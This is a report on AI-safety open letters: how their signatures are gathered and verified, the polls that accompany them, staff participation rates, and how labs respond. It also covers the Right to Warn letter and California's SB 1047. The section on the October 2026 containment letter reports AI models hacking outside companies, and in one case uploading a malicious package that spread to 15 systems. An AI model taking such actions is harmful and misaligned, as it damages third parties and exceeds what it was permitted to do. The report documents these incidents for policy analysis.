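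Recruiting in private also helps with a problem that is particularly serious for employees, who may agree with the letter but fear being one of only three people to sign. "We Will Not Be Divided" said that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that people would know this and also know that the others knew it. An organiser can build common knowledge gradually by taking conditional pledges, which count only if enough colleagues make them too. Tegmark offered lab employees this arrangement for the superintelligence statement.

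The organisers then decide how to display the names. On *Pacing the Frontier*, the first six signers came from five companies, with Schulman at the top. Dario Amodei, the only chief executive of a large lab among the leading names, was seventh. Further down, the list often alternates between Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. This order makes support look fairly even across the companies, but on launch day 533 of the 1,134 signatures came from Anthropic and 62 from Meta. The organisers may simply have wanted to show that the letter had support from several companies, which it did.

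An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed under his real name, but the organisers decided it was "cooler" to list him by his pseudonym, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

### Checking that signers are real

The 2023 pause letter is the best-known failure to check signatures. The Future of Life Institute had placed it under an embargo, which let journalists see the text early if they agreed not to report on it before a set time. Someone shared the letter on social media too soon, and people began to add false names. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's name was especially misleading because it suggested he was calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter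 Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing The Guardian, reported that the false names also included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who publicly opposed the letter.

Anthony Aguirre, a senior officer of the institute, told Gorrell that the institute had removed Altman's and Gates's names and tightened its vetting as soon as it learned of the fakes. But Altman's name reappeared after the embargo had lifted, and the rapper Ja Rule's name seems to have appeared too. In its FAQs, the institute blamed the leak for its difficulties. The leak explains the first false names but not the return of Altman's, which suggests that the form was still displaying names before anyone had checked them.

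The institute then stopped displaying new signatures while it went through the backlog. According to a notice on the page, staff had directly verified the names near the top. By then the fakes had cast doubt on the genuine signatures too. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they didn't trust any of the list, even though a Reuters reporter had confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed.

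The Future of Life Institute's later rules divide signatures into two classes. A name is "verified" if the institute has been in direct contact with the signer or found a public declaration by that person. Every other name has to pass an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of the vetting team. The email check shows only that somebody controls the address, so it blocks made-up addresses, but a prankster could still pass it by opening a new account under a plausible name. This is probably good enough for a letter with tens of thousands of public signers, because a few invented teachers would not change what the letter shows, although an invented chief executive would.

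When a letter comes from employees, the organisers must confirm that each signer works at the company, and they may also have to hide the signer's name from it. For "We Will Not Be Divided", they accepted a work email address or documents as proof, then let signers be listed anonymously. A work address is stronger evidence, but the employer may be able to see the message. Documents avoid the employer's systems, but the signer has to trust the organisers with them.

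About half of the first 450 or so signers of the February letter withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. On *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter, 267 of 1,134 signers (24%) withheld theirs on launch day. A larger share of the February signers probably did so because they were telling their own leaders to refuse a government customer, while the July signers were addressing the US government, and several of their leaders were listed above them as signers.

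Anonymous signatures make the count less reliable for outsiders. Anyone can ask a named signer whether the signature is real, and LeCun said without being asked that his was not. For an anonymous signature, outsiders have to rely on the organisers' records. Without anonymous signing, though, a letter that criticises an employer would undercount the supporters with the most to lose.

The main risk with a company's signature is that the person who signs has no authority to commit the company. Microsoft handled contact about the open-weights letter through a form on its website. An organiser who wants to be sure should confirm the signature with an executive or the legal department, since a form filled in by an engineer proves only that the engineer supports the letter. Companies can also be hard to count, because a parent company and its subsidiary may both be listed. Microsoft's total of more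 than 270 includes both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

### Personal comments

Seventy of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day added a comment, and the site soon had 76 comments. According to a notice on the site, all comments are "made in a personal capacity", which lets signers speak freely and employers disown what they say.

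Comments let a signer put doubts on record, as Joshua Achiam did, and still join. They also let organisers publish a cautious letter and still get much stronger warnings into the news, because reporters can quote the comments. The drafters had avoided describing a catastrophe, but Axios quoted Leo Gao's comparison with a runaway nuclear chain reaction and cited another OpenAI researcher who likened the race to the Manhattan Project. However, about 6% of the signers wrote a comment, and they probably feel more strongly than those who only signed.

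### Polls released with a letter

Distinguished signatories such as celebrities and scientists can't show that voters agree with a demand, so the Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its superintelligence statement in October 2025. Its press release put the poll and the famous names in the headline and included ready-made quotations. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) covered both the statement and the poll before nine in the morning on launch day.

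The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as making discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers. They also read that many AI researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in only months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

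Respondents then said how such AI should be developed. Thirty per cent said it should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette described these two groups, together 64% of adults, as "not bought in". It classed 16% as ambiguous and another 16% as bought in, which included both people who favour normal business processes and people who want development "as quickly as possible".

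The poll is real evidence of public caution, since a majority or close to it would remain even after a large error. But respondents did not vote on the letter. The answer that 34% chose mentions only confirmation of safety and control, not the letter's conditions of scientific consensus and public buy-in. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) restates the poll's condition as "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", which is closer to the letter's wording than to the poll's.

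Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone except the 5% who chose development as quickly as possible. That includes the 16% who were ambiguous and the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. People in the second group may not want a race, but they are not asking for a ban.

Other answers in the survey suggest that many views were not firmly held. Respondents could support more than one approach to regulating advanced AI, and 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least some must have supported both. The stated margin of error covers only the chance of drawing an unusual sample, not the effect of the description or the answer options.

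### Opening and closing the list

Organisers can keep collecting names after a letter is public. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on 28 July and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, 1,324 a few days later. Some of the best-known signers seem to have joined after the launch. The training company SmarterX lists Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as signers, but neither was among the prominent names at the top of the launch-day list. "We Will Not Be Divided" grew faster, from about 200 signatures in the first reported count to the nearly 900 that Fortune (2026) reported on 10 March.

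Signature totals can therefore be confusing, even when they come from the same day. Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on the pause letter on 31 March 2023. The institute's FAQs, first published that day, give totals of more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. Both could be right, because the institute was collecting names that it did not yet display and it later updated the FAQs.

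Microsoft closed the open-weights letter to new signers after the count passed 270. Its contact page now reads "We are no longer adding new signatories", but companies can still use the form to ask to be considered for "future initiatives". Once a list is closed, the host has no more signers to vet and lobbyists can quote a fixed number. The form also gives Microsoft a list of willing partners for its next campaign. The superintelligence statement stayed open for public signatures, and the institute's site later showed 134,015 signatures.

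### What share of a lab's staff signed

Whether 1,134 names is a lot depends on how many people could have signed. On the evening *Pacing the Frontier* launched, the AI researcher Andrew Trask tried to work out the share of employees who had signed at each of the three labs with the most signers. He counted each employer's name on the letter's website with his browser's text search, and took employee numbers from LinkedIn. thezvi reproduced his figures and method.

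| Employer | Signers in a copy of the list from the same day | Signers counted by Trask | Employees on LinkedIn | Trask's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 191 (all of Google) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask's counts are slightly higher than those in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made that day. He may have counted later, after more people had signed. A text search can also count one person twice, because a few entries contain both "Google DeepMind" and "Google", and the comments repeat the signer's employer. Using the lower counts would change the rates only slightly, to 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

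The headcounts are a bigger problem. LinkedIn relies on what people write in their own profiles, so it can include contractors and people who have left, and it misses employees without a profile. In February, Axios cited an estimate that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees. If the true figure in July was 8,000, the company's rate would rise to 4.4%. But no plausible change to the headcount would bring OpenAI's rate up to Anthropic's 9.8%, because with 350 signers it would need to have only about 3,600 employees.

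The Google figure is also flawed because its two numbers describe different groups. The list gives most of these signers' employer only as Google, and at least one worked in Google Cloud, while the 10,219 employees are DeepMind's alone. Counting signers from other parts of Google makes DeepMind's rate look higher than it was. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs nearly 200,000 people, so the 199 signers are 0.1% of its workforce. The same effect appears in the February letter, where Google supplied about four-fifths of the early signatures but OpenAI's staff were roughly five times as likely to sign.

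Job type matters because the letter is about automated AI research, which some employees see every day and others hardly at all. The list includes a recruiter and several people in sales, but most signers who give an informative title are researchers or engineers. If, for illustration, 2,500 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees did technical work and 500 of the 546 signers were among them, then 20% of the technical staff and 1.5% of everyone else would have signed. A lab with a larger share of sales staff would have a lower overall rate even if its researchers felt the same.

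The way organisers recruited signatories could distort the comparison even more. thezvi thinks they concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. Anthropic's 546 signatures would be a 36% response, remarkable for a public statement, if the organisers had reached only 1,500 people there by the first evening, but a much less impressive 9.8% if they had reached everyone. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI might reflect a difference in opinion, or the organisers might have had more friends at Anthropic. Anthropic employees could also see that their chief executive had signed, which made it safer for them to do the same.

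The rates therefore give a minimum level of support. At least several hundred people at Anthropic and OpenAI, including many who help run the research, were willing to support the request on the first day. The other 90% or more can't be counted as opponents, because they include people who had not heard of the letter, people who agreed but feared the consequences, and people who never sign anything. Finding out what lab employees in general think would require a confidential survey of a random sample.

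## How labs answered letters from outside the industry

Campaigners and scientists have no power over a lab beyond publicity, so a lab can usually ignore their letters without serious consequences. Lab leaders have answered only some of them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but two months later they signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. They did not sign the main letters from outsiders in 2025, which asked for binding limits.

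### Who signed the pause letter

The AI executives who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 ran companies well behind the frontier in language models. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by the time the letter became public. They included Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy, head of the small lab Conjecture. Mostaque said it was time to put commercial priorities aside. Some DeepMind researchers also signed, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the leaders of Anthropic did not.

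Mostaque and Leahy could probably sign without cancelling a training run, because their companies had nothing comparable to GPT-4. They may have been sincere, but their signatures are weak evidence that the industry would have accepted a pause, since the burden would have fallen on other firms.

According to Business Insider, Altman said at an MIT event in April that the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", although he agreed with parts of its thrust. He pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. He also complained that an earlier draft had accused OpenAI of training GPT-5, and said the company was not doing so and would not "for some time".

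The first complaint has some merit, since the letter never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The second complaint makes OpenAI's position harder to understand. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that Altman told a US Senate hearing in mid-May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months. If so, OpenAI did not expect to start training its next major model at any point during the pause the letter asked for.

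Promising to pause would still have been a bigger commitment than OpenAI's plan to hold off on training GPT-5. OpenAI could change its plan without telling anyone, whereas the letter wanted a pause that outsiders could verify. The plan also left OpenAI free to train stronger versions of GPT-4. Altman could not know whether rivals would stop, either. Google was preparing Gemini, which The Decoder expected to become Google's most powerful system later that year. A pause that every lab kept would probably have hurt Google more than OpenAI in 2023, but nobody had offered OpenAI such a pause.

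Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, did not think that asking one particular group to pause would solve the problem. More technical detail in the letter would not have answered his objection.

Elon Musk signed the letter. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reported that within weeks he was planning a rival chatbot called TruthGPT, and he launched his own lab, xAI, the same year. Adding another competitor is hard to reconcile with the letter's complaint about an "out-of-control race". It didn't strictly contradict the letter's call for a six-month pause, though, because a new company was unlikely to train anything stronger than GPT-4 in that time.

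### What the signers hoped for

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some early signers why they had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected to MIT. Of the 143 people they wrote to, 37 contributed. The students spoke to 21 of them, and others answered through online forms. The group ranged from retired academics to company heads and spanned five continents.

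Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, doubted that any signer had expected one. Several also disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a robotics researcher in South Africa, said the letter matched his beliefs "on average".

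Some signatories wanted the labs' attention. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", meaning that an executive who wanted to slow down could point to it. Perilli thought this was naive, because people with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental task a human can) would not let a group of researchers stop them. Other signatories wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models more reliable, would have been happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

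The signers also wanted very different things, so a count of names would not show support for a single policy. Perilli wanted OpenAI and other companies to let outsiders examine their data and training methods, but he did not want them to stop their work. James Koppel, a programmer, thought that nobody could safely develop anything stronger than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

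The sample is small, leans towards MIT and people who answer emails from students, and leaves out everyone who refused to sign. Struckman and Kupiec held most of the dated interviews in late April and May, when it was already clear that no major lab had agreed to pause, so some signers may have remembered themselves as less hopeful than they were. The study doesn't establish what share of all signers expected a pause. It does show that a number of well-informed people signed a text they substantially disagreed with, and hindsight is unlikely to explain that.

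Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the letter's main organiser, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its release that he also had not expected companies to stop working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He thought executives had carried on because they were in a "race to the bottom".

Altman, who refused to sign, agreed with the letter's general direction but disliked its specific request. These answers suggest that several signers held roughly the same view. Signers such as a professor at Rice could sign anyway because, unlike Altman, they would not be asked when they would halt their training runs.

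### Why lab leaders signed the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, and the signatories included many people who had not signed the pause letter. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) lists Altman, Hassabis, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Amodei's brother Dario also signed. The Center for AI Safety's (2023) signatory list also includes Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, and John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Mostaque signed both the statement and the pause letter.

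Altman had criticised the first letter for lacking nuance, and the second, which he signed, had even less. Meyer pointed out this awkwardness, but the two positions are compatible because a letter that asks for a pause has to specify where the pause falls, while a statement of priorities doesn't need that detail. It probably mattered most that the second letter requested nothing, so any lab leader could sign it without changing what their lab did.

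Meyer was more suspicious, arguing that the statement made the technology sound powerful while avoiding any action that could limit the leaders' future options. A company can benefit from a reputation for building something world-changing, but the signatures are equally consistent with a sincere belief that AI is dangerous and a reluctance to be the only company that stops. They don't show which explanation is right, because the statement included no commitment that only a sincere believer would accept.

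Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, signed only the second letter. He worked for Google when the first appeared, and he has said that he held back from criticising companies until he left in May 2023. Elon Musk signed only the first letter and doesn't seem to have explained why.

No one from Meta signed the statement, and the organisers pointed this out in their press release. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the signatories, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as TechYes noted. LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not yet exist. He thought that until someone had a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog, it was premature to discuss how to make one safe. He had also opposed the pause letter, so he was more consistent across the two letters than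 the lab leaders were.

LeCun was arguing about what kind of system could become dangerous as well as how soon. If nobody knows what a dangerous system will look like, early safety work may well be wasted on the wrong design. The signers' best answer is that waiting for the design could leave too little time to do the work. LeCun's example also looks weaker now, given what AI systems have since done in mathematics and software, but better performance on tests does not fully settle his argument.

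### Staff sign and their leaders do not

By September 2025, the labs' leaders were no longer signing such letters. Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis and Musk did not sign the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, according to Jackson (2025) in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*.

Several of their employees signed it. Transformer named Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Staff of Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, according to *Nobelpreisträger fordern "rote Linien" für Künstliche Intelligenz*, on the Swiss news site cash. Jackson adds that some signers worked, or had once worked, at xAI and the Chinese company Baidu. Goodfellow and his chief executive, Hassabis, had both signed the 2023 statement, but Hassabis did not sign in 2025.

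Jackson attributes the leaders' absence to the demand for binding regulation, arguing that AI companies believe their growth depends on the freedom to innovate. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the leaders did not give that reason themselves. They also had little need to reply. As Transformer noted, the Trump administration had already complained that many international efforts on AI promoted "burdensome regulations". A lab that opposed the red lines could leave the argument to the US government and avoid disagreeing openly with ten Nobel laureates.

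The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement followed in October. Its best-known AI signatories were scientists outside the labs, such as Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Fortune also listed business leaders such as Richard Branson. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's co-founders, had been an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). None of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI signed, and none seems to have published a reply.

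It would have been strange for the labs' leaders to sign. OpenAI and Meta were openly trying to build AI that surpasses human abilities, so their chief executives would have been calling for a ban on their own companies' main project. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's leaders might have accepted the two conditions for lifting the ban, but they would still have had to stop development until others agreed that the conditions were met.

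SiliconANGLE made the request sound even broader by reporting it as a call to suspend work on AGI, which the outlet defined as AI that can do many tasks better than humans. The statement itself covers only superintelligence. The difference is large for a lab because a ban on AI that beats people at many tasks would cover models it already sells.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The letter of 13 October 2026 recommended air-gapping cyber-capable models by default, a more limited request than a ban on superintelligence. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted it after talking to people in AI and computer security. The signers came from 34 countries, and nearly 70 of them were Canadian. The signers included the two co-leaders of the research programme at Canada's AI Safety Institute, according to Global News' *AI hacking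 will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. InfoCom reported that the list had grown from 463 names to 499 by 19 October.

The labs could not credibly dispute the facts, since they had disclosed most of them. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had hacked another company because of a testing error, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems before it was removed.

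A month before the letter, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had signed the White House safety accord, which Futurism's *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (2026) calls the "Accord on Super Intelligence". None of the companies appears to have replied to the letter directly. They could point to the accord as an answer, but it is voluntary, and the scientists wanted more.

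TVN24's Polish-language report *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* describes a hearing in the British parliament that week. A committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if British intelligence or the country's AI Security Institute warned them about a dangerous model. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate at once, and that it could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the company would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence. Both added that their companies do not always control models that other firms host.

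The companies' promise differs from the scientists' request mainly in the burden of proof. The letter would have a lab keep a cyber-capable model isolated until there was a safe way to connect it, while the companies would leave the model connected until an agency found convincing evidence of danger. In the Hugging Face case, the first sign of trouble was the intrusion itself, so acting on evidence would have been too late to protect the victim. But isolation would block legitimate work that needs the internet, and the scientists themselves treat it as a stopgap.

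Officials showed more interest in some parts of the letter than in others. BetaKit noted that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already proposed a "technology stability board" to oversee testing and release and collect incident reports. A few days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA. LeCun again did not sign. His view that the incidents were engineering failures fits the letter's first recommendation, since better isolation is an engineering remedy, but it gives less support to a new international body.

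### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

In August 2025 a group of British parliamentarians wrote to Hassabis with a narrower complaint, that Google DeepMind had broken a promise when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The accusation can be checked because it concerns one release and one written promise.

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), from the campaign group PauseAI, calls the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI volunteers emailed their representatives to ask them to sign. Sixty had signed when TIME first reported the letter on 29 August, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and the list later grew to 63. Of the 63, only 14 sit in the House of Commons, while 22 are peers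 or bishops and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The sequence of events comes mainly from a PauseAI background document, with some details from *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Opened Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to anyone, free, with no safety report |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that it had no model card yet because the release was "experimental" |
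| 9 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model internally, but did not answer questions about government testing |
| 16 April | Released a "preview" version with a six-page model card that mentioned no outside testing |
| 28 April | Added a mention of outside testers without naming them |
| By the end of June | Published longer reports that still named no outside testers |
| 29 August | Named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester, in response to the letter |

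The parliamentarians' first complaint was that Google released the model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Google replied in April that the release was experimental. The parliamentarians had a good answer to this, which was that a developer has deployed a system when anyone on the internet can use it. But the passages they quote from the commitments don't set a date for publishing a model card. Paragraph I requires a company to assess a model's risks *before* deploying it, and Google said it had done so internally. The card came 22 days after the release, which the letter rounds up to a month. PauseAI's own background document claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, and that seems about right.

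The second complaint is much stronger. Under paragraph VIII, a company must explain "how, if at all" outside actors such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks. A company that involved no government could keep this promise just by saying so. Google did not answer when a journalist asked, and its reports over the following months did not mention governments either. The commitments do allow companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information (Fortune, 2025). The name of a government institute seems unlikely to qualify, especially since Google disclosed it in August.

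Google's best defence would be that paragraph VIII refers to a company's "AI models" in general, so one description of its testing process might cover every release. The parliamentarians wanted disclosure for each model, which is more than the wording requires. Even on the looser reading, Google should have been able to answer a direct question about its most capable model.

Google rejected the accusation. In a statement that Nolan quotes, a spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson added that Google's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", but did not say when those checks had taken place. Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with U.K. AISI only after the model's release on 25 March.

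This matters more than the late model card, because if the institute received the model after the public did, its findings could not have affected the decision to release it. Paragraph I says that companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google was probably entitled to go ahead without the institute. But government testers had not checked Gemini 2.5 before its release, and a reader of the August statement could easily have concluded that they had.

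Google's reply partly met one of the letter's three requests by naming one outside tester. It did not meet the other two, which were to define deployment and give a timetable for future safety reports.

Other companies were open to the same criticism. According to Nolan, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". PauseAI had some reason to pick Google, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably the most capable model released by then. Unlike the red lines call or the superintelligence statement, this letter got a specific reply from the company within a day. It is harder for a lab to ignore a letter about a promise it signed than one about a policy it never supported, because silence about the promise looks like an admission.

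### Responses by lab

The table covers signatures and public replies. "Leader" means the chief executive, or Elon Musk for xAI, which was not yet operating publicly when the two 2023 letters appeared.

| Letter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Leader declined and gave reasons | Leader did not sign | Leader did not sign; some staff did | Leader did not sign; chief AI scientist opposed it | Leader signed |
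| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Leader and staff signed | Leader and president signed | Leader and staff signed | No one signed; chief AI scientist gave reasons | Leader did not sign |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro letter, August 2025 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Company rejected the accusation | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Senior staff signed; leader did not | Staff signed; leader did not | Senior staff signed; leader did not | No known response | Current or former staff signed; leader did not |
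| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Leader did not sign; no known reply | Leader did not sign; no known reply | Leader did not sign; no known reply | Leader did not sign; no known reply | Leader did not sign; no known reply |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | No known reply; had joined the White House accord | No known reply; had joined the accord | No known reply; Google had joined the accord | No known reply; had joined the accord | No known reply; had joined the accord |

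## Letters written by the labs' own employees

A lab can ignore a letter from campaigners with little consequence, but it needs its own researchers. They see how a new model behaves before the public does, and a competitor may hire them if they leave. They also have more to lose than outsiders, because an employee who publicly criticises the company may breach a confidentiality agreement, forfeit shares or lose their job.

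Employees have leverage mainly over their managers. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, employees used an open letter to press for his return, and he came back within days. A commenter on thezvi's post about *Pacing the Frontier* thought the 2023 letter worked because it put pressure on management, and doubted that a letter to the US government would work as well. thezvi wants lab employees to organise soon because he expects them to "lose their leverage over time". He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a lab has less to fear from a researcher quitting if AI systems do most of the research.

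Employers have punished staff over letters before. In 2022 SpaceX employees circulated a letter demanding that the company distance itself from Elon Musk's behaviour on Twitter, and SpaceX fired staff over it, according to Fortune (2022). Retaliation can be hard to prove, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular reassignment is routine or a punishment. Two long-time Google employees, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, wrote in an internal letter that the company had retaliated against them for organising colleagues. Google denied this and told Fortune (2019) that it commonly gives employees new assignments.

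### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known early letter from AI lab staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), was published on 4 June 2024 and asked AI companies to let current and former employees speak publicly about the technology's dangers. According to Time, 11 of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

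The signers argued that labs knew a great deal that the public didn't about their models' abilities and the quality of their safeguards, but had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with anyone else. That left employees among the few people who could hold a lab to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks were "not yet regulated". In 2024, a researcher who thought a lab had skipped an important safety test might have had no offence to report.

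The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding pay or shares already earned. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted companies to support open criticism, provided it protected trade secrets.

Their remaining request, probably the hardest for a company to accept, was that employees be able to publish confidential information about risks without retaliation if other channels had failed. Until a company had an adequate anonymous process, its employees would remain free to go straight to the public, which would give the company a reason to set one up quickly. But the signers did not specify who would decide whether the process was adequate, and an employee could misjudge which details were safe to publish.

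The concern about shares arose because OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements tied to equity they had already earned. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported that the company said it had since reversed this policy. For someone whose savings were mostly in company shares, such an agreement could have been a stronger deterrent than the threat of dismissal, because it would still apply after they left.

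The signatures suggest that the deterrents were strong. Seven signers gave their names, and all but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had left the companies listed beside them. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously. The named signers were therefore mostly former employees, who could speak more freely but knew less about what the labs were doing by then.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget. Its safety committee is led by board members and the company's own safety leaders, but the signers wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company. Google and Anthropic did not respond to Engadget.

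Employees who sign can also lose influence over the work they care about. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest and cuts their funding. When some of them speak out, the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job.

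Two weeks after the letter appeared, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length at the start of *SB 1047* (2024), its official analysis of a state AI bill.

### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). The tests would have covered dangers such as attacks on public infrastructure (The Markup, 2024). The bill would also have protected employees who reported risks, turning part of the "Right to Warn" request into law. One of its sponsors was Encode Justice, the youth group that later helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* under the name Encode AI.

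Both supporters and opponents of the bill wrote letters about it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it did not create a licensing regime. They also cited lab employees' accounts to support its whistleblower protections. More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator, however, warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to LAist. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives also wrote to oppose it, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

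The labs were divided over California's bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation. This was awkward for OpenAI because Altman had asked Congress for government intervention in AI a year earlier. A company can want national rules without wanting each state to write its own, but California's bill was the one that could have become law that year.

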